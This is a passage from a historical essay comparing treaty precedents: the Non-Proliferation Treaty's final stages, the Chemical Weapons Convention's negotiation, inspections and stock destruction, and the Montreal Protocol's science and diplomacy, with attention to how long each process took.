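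Article VI was Mexico's idea, but the superpowers controlled its wording and included no deadline or list of measures. The Acronym Institute describes it as imposed on states that had wanted much more. India wanted the nuclear powers to freeze their arsenals and to protect other countries from nuclear threats. The United States was reluctant to take on new military commitments during the Vietnam War, and the Soviet government would not rule out a nuclear attack on West Germany while American nuclear weapons were based there. The treaty therefore contained no security guarantee, and a UN Security Council resolution in June 1968 offered a weaker one.

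The American government wanted the treaty to be permanent, but West Germany and Italy did not want to be bound forever if other countries built the bomb. The parties settled on 25 years, after which a conference would decide on an extension. In 1995 that conference made the treaty permanent. A review conference every five years eased some of West Germany's worries about being locked in.

On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the text by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than fifty other countries signed the treaty on 1 July. It needed ratification by those three governments and 40 others to enter into force. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August added to a debate in the United States over whether to ratify. The treaty took effect on 5 March 1970 with 46 parties.

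### How much was waiting

| Period | Months | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| October 1958 – December 1961 | 38 | Ireland wins acceptance of the principle |
| December 1961 – August 1965 | 44 | Talks, but no draft treaty |
| August 1965 – August 1966 | 12 | Rival drafts, deadlock over NATO |
| August 1966 – January 1968 | 17 | The substance settled, including inspections |
| January – July 1968 | 5 | Amendments, UN vote, signature |
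| July 1968 – March 1970 | 20 | Ratification |

For 56 months, about two-fifths of the total, from Resolution 1665 to August 1966, the superpowers accepted the same principle but could not turn it into a treaty. Between the start of 1967 and March 1970, governments filled in the article on inspections, added four articles for the states without nuclear weapons, agreed on a duration, won the vote and completed the ratifications. The lead time was more than eleven years from the first official proposal, but about three and a half from the point where both superpowers were ready to bargain.

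The years of delay had some benefits. The Geneva committee gave American and Soviet diplomats a place to meet, and by 1967 they knew one another well enough to try out compromises before their governments had approved them. Hunt also argues that the early failures gave the countries without nuclear weapons a chance to shape the treaty. If the superpowers had agreed in 1963, the text might well have lacked most of what Mexico obtained.

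### The spread during and after the talks

During the talks, the number of nuclear states rose from three to six. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. The Arms Control Association dates Israel's capability to about 1967, and Hunt dates it to around 1968. The treaty set the cutoff for nuclear-weapon status at 1 January 1967, so France and China counted as legitimate nuclear powers and Israel did not.

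An earlier treaty would probably not have stopped France, China or Israel. France tested within a year and a half of Aiken's first speech. China called the finished treaty discriminatory and refused to sign, and Israel has never joined. The delay may have mattered more in India. Hunt thinks a treaty that more countries would have joined was possible before China's test, when Indian leaders were still committed to a ban on nuclear weapons. By December 1967 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was telling a Canadian diplomat that, with China and Pakistan as neighbours, she had to keep the nuclear option open. Pakistan would not sign unless India did. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan tested in 1998.

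This loss is real if Hunt is right, but it is speculative. India's conditions included a halt to all nuclear tests and to the production of bomb material. The superpowers were both still improving their arsenals and had refused a complete test ban in 1963, so India might have stayed out of the treaty whenever it was concluded.

Membership also grew slowly once the treaty was in force. It had 91 members in 1975 and 138 in 1990. China and France joined only in 1992, twenty-four years after the treaty opened for signature, though France had said in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a member. Today the treaty has 190 members, and India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan remain outside.

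### Kennedy's warning and the nine

On 21 March 1963 Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. By the end of the 1970s at most eight did, counting India, which had carried out a test, and South Africa, which had a secret programme. According to the Arms Control Association, nine states are known to have them now: the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

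The treaty cannot be credited with all of this gap, because Kennedy was describing a possibility. A secret Pentagon memorandum from the month before had named eight countries likely to be *able* to make a bomb within ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. Ability did spread roughly as the Pentagon expected, and the IAEA thinks that nearly thirty states could now build a bomb. But the Pentagon could not predict how many would choose to. Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany never did. All but Sweden were under American protection, which might have kept those four from building a bomb even without a treaty.

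Membership is also a poor measure of the treaty's effect, since governments that wanted the bomb could stay out, as India, Israel and Pakistan did. South Africa built six devices and dismantled them before it joined in 1991, apparently because apartheid was ending. Taiwan's secret programme ended under American pressure. North Korea joined, then withdrew in 2003 and later built weapons. A State Department analyst had warned in 1968 that a member could legally come close to a bomb and then leave.

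Some governments fought hard to avoid signing the treaty, which is better evidence that it mattered. John Gorton, the Australian prime minister, objected in 1968 to giving up the nuclear option for 25 years, and officials of Australia's atomic energy commission told American visitors that they could make a weapon at very short notice. Australia signed in 1970 but ratified only in 1973, after the Labor Party had won power. The change of government mattered a great deal, but the treaty let the new government turn its policy into a commitment that its successors would have to break openly.

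Scholars quoted by the National Security Archive also disagree about how much the treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The Norwegian analysts Morten Maerli and Sverre Lodgaard believe there would have been many more nuclear states without it. Etel Solingen, a political scientist, credits it with some successes but thinks leaders' need to survive in domestic politics may have mattered more. The article *Durable institution under fire?* credits the wider regime built around the treaty, including inspections and export controls, with helping to curb the spread.

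The pace of proliferation fits either view. Six states acquired the bomb in the 25 years before the treaty took effect. Four have built one in the more than fifty years since, and one of those gave it up. Part of that slowdown would probably have happened anyway, because the countries with the strongest motives tended to go first. The treaty most likely kept a few undecided countries from building the bomb, and it made American pressure on others easier to justify. No one knows whether the treaty stopped two countries or ten.

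## The Chemical Weapons Convention, 1968–2023

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is the slowest of the four precedents. Diplomats in Geneva put chemical weapons on their agenda in 1968 and agreed on a treaty in September 1992. The treaty entered into force in April 1997, and the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stocks in July 2023, fifty-five years after the talks began.

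### A ban on use, and the choice to take biology first

Poison gas caused about 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, including some 100,000 deaths. In 1925 governments meeting in Geneva considered a ban on exporting it, but many objected that this would favour countries that already had the weapons or could make them. They settled for the Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but leaves states free to make and store them. Some forty states reserved a right to retaliate in kind (Bernauer, *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, UNIDIR, 1990), so most governments read the Protocol as a promise not to use gas first. The United States did not join until 1975.

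So the great powers could legally build stockpiles, and they did. At the end of the Cold War, the Soviet Union had 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent and the United States had 29,000, according to Ian Kenyon's *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*. Kenyon had been a member of the British delegation in Geneva and later ran the body that prepared the treaty's inspectorate.

Criticism at the United Nations of American forces' use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam helped bring chemical and biological weapons onto the Geneva agenda. Britain proposed separating the two and offered a draft treaty on biological weapons in 1969. That November President Nixon renounced biological weapons and announced that the United States would destroy its stocks. Soldiers thought germs too unpredictable to be much use in battle, so a state that cheated would gain little, and Western governments could accept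 a ban without inspections. The Soviet Union and its allies held out for a single treaty covering both kinds of weapon until March 1971. Delegates then quickly agreed on a text, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. The Trench's *Introduction to Historical Notes, Issue #3* recounts how its members have been trying to add verification ever since.

Some governments feared that a chemical ban would now be forgotten, so the biological treaty obliges its members to keep negotiating one in good faith. The official reason for separating the two bans was that gas had real military value and banning it would require strict checks. Bernauer is sceptical of this, because armies that valued gas were also reluctant to give it up.

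### Drafts without inspectors

In 1972 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a chemical treaty modelled on the biological one. It provided for consultations and, as a last resort, a complaint to the UN Security Council, but no international inspections. Most Western governments found this unacceptable.

In 1974 Japan proposed that states first ban only the chemicals whose absence they could verify, then extend the ban as verification improved. This might have produced a modest treaty years earlier, but it would probably have stalled over inspections too. Japan also wanted international inspectors to visit sites on request, which the Soviet government opposed. The United States and the Soviet Union ruled out the gradual approach in 1979–80 by agreeing that the ban should be comprehensive from the start.

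They reached that agreement in bilateral talks, announced in 1974 and held from 1976 to 1980. The talks ended without a joint draft as East–West relations worsened, but according to Kenyon they settled many of the key provisions of the eventual treaty. States would declare what they had and destroy it within ten years. They would control precursors, the chemicals used to make the weapons, and set up a permanent secretariat. Each state could keep one small plant making the most toxic agents for permitted purposes such as research on protection. A state could ask for an inspection on another's territory, but the other state could refuse.

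The Geneva conference, by then called the Committee on Disarmament, set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980, twelve years after the subject reached its agenda. In 1982 the Soviet Union accepted regular international checks on the destruction of stocks, but not on civilian industry. Fifty diplomats from thirty countries attended a United States workshop on verification at Tooele, Utah, in November 1983. The Soviet Union and all its allies except Romania declined the invitation, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

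On 18 April 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva. Any member could request an inspection of another member's government sites at 48 hours' notice, and the other could not refuse. The draft excluded private companies because the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The Soviet government dismissed the draft at once. It objected that, because the state owned all its factories, the rule would have opened all Soviet industry to inspection while exempting most of America's.

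Even so, the delegates took the structure of their shared draft, the "rolling text", from the American text. They updated the draft every year. Agreed wording went in directly, disputed wording went in brackets, and delegations recorded their reservations in footnotes. Agreements reached in one session therefore survived into the next, even when governments were barely cooperating. The delegates' mandate, though, allowed them to work on the convention "except for its final drafting". Most of them wanted to delete that phrase, but the United States was still resisting in 1989.

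### How to inspect an ordinary industry

IAEA inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which few plants handle. Chemical weapons are much harder to police because they are made from the same materials, and sometimes with the same equipment, as pesticides, plastics and medicines. German chemists found the first nerve agents in the 1930s while looking for insecticides. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* warned American companies that the treaty would affect even makers of ballpoint pens, because some ink solvents can be used to make mustard gas. Thousands of plants around the world might need monitoring, and a modern multi-purpose plant can switch products quickly.

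Inspectors could not monitor every chemical equally closely, so the negotiators ranked chemicals by risk, a method Sweden proposed in 1985. A chemical's rank depends on how toxic it is, how useful it would be for making weapons and how much legitimate industry relies on it. The resulting lists are called schedules. The table shows the controls that Bernauer found in the 1989 draft, with one example chemical for each schedule.

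| Schedule | Civilian use | Example | Controls in the 1989 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Sarin, a nerve agent | Strict production limits, declarations, inspections |
| 2 | Small to large | Thiodiglycol, an ink solvent and mustard gas precursor | Declarations and inspections, no production limits |
| 3 | Large to very large | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | Declarations only |

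Declarations come first, since inspectors need something to check. Under the treaty, each member has 30 days to declare its weapons, its weapons plants and its plans for destroying them, and it also reports on industry that handles the listed chemicals. In a routine inspection, officials check a declared plant against its declaration, and they can audit its records and take samples. The negotiators drafted model agreements to fix in advance which parts of a plant inspectors could enter.

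Routine inspections covered only declared plants, and a government that was cheating was unlikely to declare the plant it used. In 1988, West Germany proposed that inspectors choose plants at random from national registers and spend a few hours checking that they were not making any listed chemical. Britain's 1989 version extended these visits to military sites and gave each country a quota. The final treaty includes checks on plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC).

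The last resort is a challenge inspection, which one member demands because it suspects another of breaking the treaty. Governments wanted to be able to demand one anywhere, but they worried about what a hostile state might learn by inspecting them. In 1986 Britain suggested letting the accused state offer something short of full access, such as samples taken around the building, if that would answer the suspicion. By 2023 no member had requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well the procedure works.

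Companies had a similar worry about trade secrets. In 1989 the negotiators added an annex on confidentiality, which required the inspectorate to classify what it learnt, bound inspectors to secrecy and let a plant identify equipment unrelated to the inspection. The negotiators never settled how much verification would be enough. The usual standard was that inspectors should be able to detect a militarily significant violation, but a quantity of nerve gas that is significant for a small country with a hostile neighbour may be trivial for a superpower.

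### What moved governments

The Soviet position changed within about twenty months. In January 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev said the Soviet Union would declare its stockpiles and weapons plants soon after the treaty took effect. In February 1987 his government agreed to let inspectors see the stockpiles, and in March it admitted for the first time that it had chemical weapons. In April it announced it had stopped making them. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted challenge inspections at short notice with no right of refusal. That October about 130 representatives of 51 countries, along with 50 journalists, visited the Soviet chemical weapons site at Shikhany.

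Bernauer attributes the change mainly to events inside the Soviet Union and its allies. Michael Moss agrees in his doctoral thesis, *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2001), which is based partly on help from former negotiators. He concludes that political change in the Soviet Union shaped the outcome more than the wish for a compromise, which almost all delegates shared.

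The other cause usually given is Iraq's use of gas in its war with Iran. A UN report of March 1984 confirmed the use of mustard gas and a nerve agent on the battlefield, and Kenyon recalls a new sense of urgency in Geneva. Photographs of the Iraqi town of Halabja, where Iraqi forces gassed Kurdish civilians in March 1988, helped win public support for a ban. OPCW (2020), a fact sheet from the treaty's inspectorate, lists both Halabja and better relations between the superpowers as causes.

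The timing better supports the Soviet explanation. Bernauer calls progress in 1984 and 1985 "modest", although gas attacks were already under way and the UN had confirmed them. The negotiators settled much of the text on destruction and declarations in 1987, before Halabja. In January 1989, after Halabja, 149 states met in Paris and condemned chemical weapons, but that year's session in Geneva made no significant progress on any major political issue. The gas attacks probably made it harder for governments to abandon the talks, and they gave the UN practice in investigating such attacks. The attacks did not resolve the dispute over inspections.

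Supporters of new American weapons also claimed some credit. In 1985 Congress agreed to fund binary munitions, shells in which two less toxic chemicals mix in flight to form a nerve agent, partly to push the Soviet Union to accept inspections. The Soviet government said in 1987 that the programme did not affect its approach. It might have said so even if the pressure was working, but Bernauer also finds that the programme had only a limited effect on the talks.

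### Trial inspections and the chemical companies

Once the principle of inspection was settled, negotiators had to find out whether it would work in a real factory. They had a little experience to draw on. The Western European Union, a defence alliance, had inspected West German plants since 1956 as a condition of the country's rearmament, and Australia and the Netherlands had run trials by 1986. In 1988 the negotiators agreed on guidelines for larger trials. Eighteen countries, including Brazil and the Soviet Union, inspected plants on their own territory and reported the results, nearly all of them during 1989.

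Most of the trials took place at plants handling Schedule 2 chemicals, and they showed practical problems that the drafters had missed or underestimated:

- In a plant that made several products, it was hard to say where the "facility" to be inspected began and ended.
- The model agreements for individual plants needed rewriting.
- A careful audit of a company's records could reduce the need for samples.
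- The instruments for analysing samples on the spot were not fully developed.

West Germany tested its own proposed method in June 1989 and reported that a few hours were enough to show, with a high degree of certainty, that a plant was doing nothing forbidden. Britain practised challenge inspections at its own military sites, including ammunition facilities.

Chemical companies were late to support the convention. American firms had lobbied against the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s, but in October 1987 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made about 90% of the country's basic chemicals, announced its support for the new treaty. It asked for protection of confidential information and opposed any expansion of the planned checks. European and Japanese associations took similar positions. Bernauer attributes the timing to the sudden prospect of a treaty. The industry may also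 have wanted to repair its reputation, which had been damaged by Agent Orange, the herbicide used in Vietnam.

From 1987, company representatives met the negotiators regularly in Geneva. In September 1989 they joined officials from 66 states at a conference in Canberra, where the world's chemical industry collectively backed a ban for the first time. Industry's involvement mattered for ratification as well as drafting, since companies that had helped write the rules were less likely to oppose them in parliament. By the time the US Senate debated the treaty, FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* listed four American trade associations in favour, although the treaty would affect about 2,000 companies.

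The inspection rules for industry took about seven years to develop, from Sweden's proposal in 1985 to the final text. Much of this work could have started earlier, because a government can rehearse inspections in its own factories without a treaty or Soviet consent. But companies and ministries showed little interest in rehearsals until a treaty looked likely, so an earlier programme would have needed a sponsor willing to pay for work with no visible use.

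### The text of 1992

Five years passed between Shevardnadze's concession and the agreed text. Technical work took some of that time, but governments also had political reasons to delay. In 1987 France proposed letting each member hold a "security stockpile" of one or two thousand tonnes during the ten years of destruction. Almost every other delegation objected, and France withdrew the idea in September 1988. In September 1989 Bush, by then president, offered to destroy 98% of American stocks within eight years of the treaty's entry into force, provided the Soviet Union joined. The United States would keep the last 2% until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. The Soviet government rejected that condition. The United States was also still producing binary weapons.

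In May 1991, after the war against Iraq, Bush dropped the 2% condition and promised that under the treaty the United States would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation. A 1992 Conference on Disarmament paper describes three decades of discussion, with a real sense of urgency only in the last year or so. The delegates reached agreement sixteen months after Bush's announcement. The superpowers had taken about as long to settle the substance of the NPT after the American government gave up the NATO fleet.

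The drafting method used in the last few months also helped. The delegates asked their chairman, the German ambassador Adolf Ritter von Wagner, to write a complete text instead of bargaining over each remaining bracketed passage. His version of 22 June, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), came in a 261-page document. He issued a revised version in August. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), the 39 member states then had to accept or reject it whole, although some, including China and Pakistan, had wanted changes. The conference adopted it on 3 September.

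### Preparing the inspectorate

The treaty opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 states signed within two days. It would enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but not before January 1995, which gave everyone at least two years to prepare. The Los Angeles Times had expected the process to take up to two years, but it took more than four. Hungary was the 65th state to ratify, in the autumn of 1996, and the treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997.

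The signatories used the interval to build the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that would carry out inspections. A Preparatory Commission in The Hague, whose staff Kenyon led, wrote detailed procedures, recruited and trained inspectors, bought equipment, set up data systems and found a headquarters. For most of this time nobody knew when the treaty would take effect. According to Moss, Hungary's ratification then set off a "frantic rush" among governments that did not want to miss the first conference of members, which caused the commission considerable difficulty. The treaty took effect with 87 members. The United States had ratified four days earlier, and Russia followed in November.

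OPCW inspectors began work in June 1997, within weeks of the treaty's entry into force. The IAEA had taken five years to start inspections, largely because its members were still arguing about whether to have them. The CWC's members had already agreed to inspections in the treaty text and had paid for four years of preparation.

Industry inspections started more slowly. The United States, which had pressed for inspections since the 1970s, did not publish the necessary regulations until 1999. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau responsible, submitted the first American industry declarations in March 2000, nearly three years after the treaty took effect, and the first inspection of an American company's plant followed in May. The trials of the late 1980s had evidently left some questions about inspections unresolved. Goldman (2002), an American official, complained that the Preparatory Commission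 and the OPCW had paid too little attention to how inspectors should check a plant for the absence of Schedule 1 chemicals. As a result, he said, inspectors had reached conflicting interpretations and recorded "uncertainties" against American plants in 2000 and 2001.

### Destroying the stocks

After the Second World War, governments dumped most of their chemical weapons at sea. The CWC forbids dumping at sea and gave members ten years from its entry into force, until April 2007, to destroy all the weapons they had declared. The conference of members could extend the deadline by up to five years. The United States and Russia, which together held more than nine-tenths of the declared weapons, both took the extension and missed the new deadline of April 2012. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States finished on 7 July 2023, when workers at an army depot in Kentucky destroyed the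 last rocket. By then, the OPCW had verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent across all members.

Efforts to destroy chemical weapons ran into trouble well before the treaty existed. In 1985 Congress ordered the US army to destroy its older weapons by September 1994, but by 1989 it had moved the date to 1997. The Soviet Union completed a destruction plant at Chapayevsk in early 1989, but people in the heavily polluted area objected, and within months the government announced that it would use the building for training instead. In the United States, residents near the depots in Kentucky and Colorado opposed incineration, and Congress told the army to develop other methods. Kenyon noted in 2000 that rising environmental standards had made destruction far harder and more expensive. The negotiators had settled on ten years for destruction in the 1970s, when the two superpowers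 had little experience of destroying weapons on this scale.

The declared stocks are also not quite all of the world's chemical weapons. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have never joined the convention. At the 1989 Paris conference, some Arab governments argued that they could not give up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over a declared stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using gas.

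## The Montreal Protocol, 1974–1990

The Montreal Protocol is the fastest of the four precedents. Governments opened formal talks in December 1986 and signed the treaty in September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. But chemists had published the warning behind it in 1974, and the treaty was weak until governments turned it into a ban in 1990.

### What the chemicals do to ozone

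Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that companies began to use in the 1930s. They are cheap, stable, nonflammable and nontoxic. Companies used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean computer chips. Manufacturers of fire extinguishers used halons, which are related compounds that contain bromine.

Ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, lies mostly in the stratosphere, above about ten kilometres, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that damages DNA and causes skin cancer. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, described the science and the talks to a Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). He said that in 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan suggested that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone in a chain reaction, but they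 knew of little chlorine there.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, found a large source. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then takes part in two reactions:

1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can attack another ozone molecule, so a single atom can destroy many thousands. Because some CFCs last more than a century in the atmosphere, the damage would continue long after factories stopped making them.

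Molina and Rowland's theory, for which they shared a Nobel Prize in 1995, was still unproven when the treaty talks opened. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Computer models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels, and their results changed with each revision.

### Eleven years to a treaty without limits

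The United States acted on the theory early. In 1977 Congress authorised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that might "reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere, so the agency did not have to prove damage first. The government banned CFCs in most spray cans the next year. Some Nordic states took similar action, according to Smith (2010), a former State Department official. CFCs in spray cans were easy to replace because other propellants already existed, but CFC use in refrigeration, foam and electronics kept growing.

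The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) moved more slowly. According to *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the UN's work on the problem by Stephen Andersen and K. Madhava Sarma, UNEP's governing council set up a negotiating group in 1981, the group had a draft convention in 1982, and the Nordic countries gave it the first specific proposal to control CFCs in 1983. The United States and Canada came to support the proposal. These countries wanted other governments to ban CFCs in spray cans, as they had done. The European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, preferred a cap on production capacity. It already had such a cap, and the rule would have cost its companies little because they had capacity to spare.

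The Vienna Convention of March 1985 was a framework convention that committed its members to little more than cooperation on research and set no limits on CFCs. Twenty states signed it, according to *This Day in History*, an online calendar of environmental events.

The same conference passed a resolution that proved more important. It authorised UNEP to reopen negotiations "with a 1987 target for arriving at a legally binding protocol", after a workshop on the costs and effects of possible controls. European industry opposed the resolution and many governments were unenthusiastic, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that draws on Benedick's book of the same name. Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands supported it despite the EC's general reluctance, and UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, won over developing countries.

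### Nine months of formal talks

Governments prepared thoroughly before the formal talks opened. About 150 scientists had recently completed a joint assessment of the stratosphere of nearly 1,100 pages. It gave opposing governments the same data to argue from, which Benedick considers a precondition for agreement. In 1986 UNEP held workshops on economics and the environment. Benedick spent months settling disputes between American departments. He also used a workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, to persuade sceptical companies that the threat was real, according to Smith's article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010).

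After the opening session in December 1986, delegates met in Vienna in February 1987 and in Geneva in April. Andersen and Sarma call the Geneva session the "breakthrough". In July a legal group in The Hague prepared the seventh revised draft, which UNEP (1987) issued before the final conference in Montreal.

The EC was the main opponent of strong controls, and it could not agree with the United States on what to limit. The Americans wanted to limit consumption, meaning production plus imports minus exports, while the Europeans wanted to limit only production. Robert Reinstein, the trade official who negotiated this article for the United States, describes the stalemate in an oral history published by ADST, which records American diplomats' recollections.

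Suppose a region makes 100 tonnes of CFCs, uses 60 and exports 40, roughly Europe's position. If a treaty halved production, the region could stop exporting and use all 50 tonnes it still made. Its own supply would fall by only 10 tonnes, while its customers abroad would lose all of theirs. A treaty that halved consumption would cut the region's own use to 30 tonnes.

Reinstein and a friend from the European Commission worked out a compromise over dinner and "too much beer". The treaty would limit both production and consumption, with some allowance for companies to close plants and concentrate output in the rest. Neither man's instructions allowed him to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it and then each promised to consult his government. The EPA objected, and Reinstein won approval from Washington only during the final session in Montreal.

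In the spring of 1987, opponents of regulation inside the Reagan administration also tried to reverse the American position and remove Benedick. They argued, among other things, that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Public ridicule of this argument helped persuade President Reagan to keep the strong position. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, describes the dispute as a contest between two kinds of nationalism. In his view, the treaty's American supporters were using it to impose on other countries a level of protection the United States already enforced at home.

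On 16 September 1987, 24 states signed the protocol.

### Did it take two years?

People often say that governments negotiated the protocol in about two years. This roughly fits the time from the Vienna Convention to the signing in Montreal. It also fits the time from the first formal session to entry into force, though few people who use the figure mean that. The table gives the length in years for several start and end points.

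| Counting from | To signature (September 1987) | To entry into force (January 1989) | To agreement on a full phase-out (June 1990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland's paper (June 1974) | 13.2 | 14.5 | 16.0 |
| UNEP's negotiating group (May 1981) | 6.3 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| Vienna Convention (March 1985) | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| First formal session on the protocol (December 1986) | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

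The bargaining took less time than the two-year figure suggests, because governments spent the first twenty months after Vienna on studies and workshops. The whole process took much longer, since it included a decade of research, the American law of 1977, and four years of UNEP talks in which governments learnt what the others would refuse. A foundation that decided in 1981 to support those talks would have waited more than six years for a signed text with any limits in it.

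The protocol's conditions for entry into force also saved time. It needed only eleven ratifications, provided that those states accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65. The protocol took effect fifteen months after signature. The Vienna Convention, which needed twenty ratifications and imposed much weaker obligations, had taken three and a half years.

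### What the ozone hole changed

Another common account credits the discovery of the ozone hole. In May 1985 three British scientists reported in *Nature* that ozone over their Antarctic station at Halley Bay was about 40% lower in early spring than it had been in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed unbelievable. American and Japanese satellites had also measured ozone over the region, but according to Benedick, their software automatically rejected readings so far below what the models predicted.

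The ozone "hole" is an area where ozone falls below 220 Dobson units, a measure of the total ozone overhead. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), the lowest reading of the year fell from 194 units in 1979 to 124 in 1985.

The cause of the ozone hole was still open to debate as governments moved towards controls, according to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*. The British scientists suspected chlorine, but Benedick recalls that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the talks. The models had not predicted it, and it might have had natural causes. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), however, recounts the episode as though the 1985 paper had shown that CFCs were to blame.

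The models had left out the effect of polar clouds. Ice clouds form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic stratosphere, and ozone-destroying reactions take place on the surface of the ice (Burgess 2015, *Benchmarks*). While delegates were bargaining in Montreal, an expedition was measuring the chemistry of the ozone hole. Its first results came out about two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, concluded that CFCs and halons had caused the hole. It also found that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had declined between 1969 and 1986.

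The hole cannot explain the decision to seek a protocol by 1987, because governments made that decision in Vienna two months before the paper appeared. It may well have made them try harder, though. Goodman and Bogart, in *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, say the discovery prompted the Reagan administration to intensify its discussions with industry and other governments, and Reinstein calls it one of the big events affecting the talks. Benedick, who was at the talks, gives the hole less weight, but a smaller role for it suits his argument that governments can act before they have proof.

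Both accounts can be right. The hole made the danger easier to imagine and damaged confidence in models that had been fairly reassuring. But governments agreed only to halve their use of CFCs while the hole's cause was in doubt, and agreed to end that use after scientists had established the cause.

### The producers and their substitutes

A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest was DuPont, an American company. Its main European competitors were ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in West Germany. European executives often sat on official delegations. Benedick says his team once came across an official EC instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead.

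American companies accepted controls first. In September 1986, three months before the formal talks, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented about 500 producers and users, announced that it would accept international limits. That year, a DuPont spokesman also said there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". The two positions are consistent. American companies had already lost most of the spray-can market, and the EPA could impose further limits on them without restricting their European competitors, whereas a treaty would bind both.

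DuPont may also have expected to profit. Reinstein says DuPont was working on substitutes while ICI did not yet have any, and he came to see the talks as partly a trade negotiation. But this advantage was still mostly in the future. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely, and in 1987 many uses of CFCs still had no commercial replacement. Older refrigerants did not solve the problem, since ammonia is toxic and propane burns easily.

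The treaty therefore set targets that existing technology could not meet. It gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, because they now knew that the market for CFCs would shrink. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. AT&T announced that a solvent made from citrus fruit could replace one of the CFCs used to clean circuit boards. Within days of the Ozone Trends Panel's report in March 1988, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

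American companies also paid for some of the science. The British government, which opposed strict controls, stopped funding the Antarctic research in 1985, soon after the research had revealed the ozone hole. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body that would later back the chemical weapons ban, replaced the lost funding. Its members hoped the results would show that controls were unnecessary, but they wanted the uncertainty resolved either way.

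### A treaty built to tighten

The 1987 text covered eight chemicals, five CFCs and three halons. Industrialised countries would freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. (Reinstein remembers the halving as due by 1992, which is earlier than the treaty required.) Halon consumption would only be frozen, and the American and Soviet governments both wanted to protect military uses of halons, such as fire extinguishers in aircraft cockpits.

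The drafters expected to revise these figures, and they provided for two kinds of change. Members can *adjust* the cuts for a chemical already on the list, making them deeper or earlier. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, though under the 1987 text that majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption. The decision binds every member six months after notification, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an *amendment*, which binds only the states that ratify it.

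The treaty also provided for expert panels to review the science, technology and economics at least every four years. In October 1988, at an informal meeting in The Hague, officials set up a technical and economic panel that included experts from industry. Reinstein found industry experts useful in the negotiating room. When a delegate later proposed controlling every form of the solvent trichloroethane, Reinstein consulted the industry representatives behind him, who told him that one of the two forms did not affect ozone.

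Trade measures discouraged states from staying out of the treaty. A country that did not join could have taken over the market for cheap CFC refrigerators while members paid for substitutes. The treaty therefore banned trade in the chemicals themselves with non-members. It also provided for later restrictions on products containing them, from a list members would draw up, and for a study of whether to restrict goods made with them but not containing them, such as electronics. Reinstein says the measures were aimed at countries like South Korea, whose government had ignored American invitations to the talks. To comply with world trade rules, the treaty exempted non-members that took equivalent measures, and only Colombia needed the exemption. Reinstein recalls that members never had to impose the restrictions, because everyone eventually joined.

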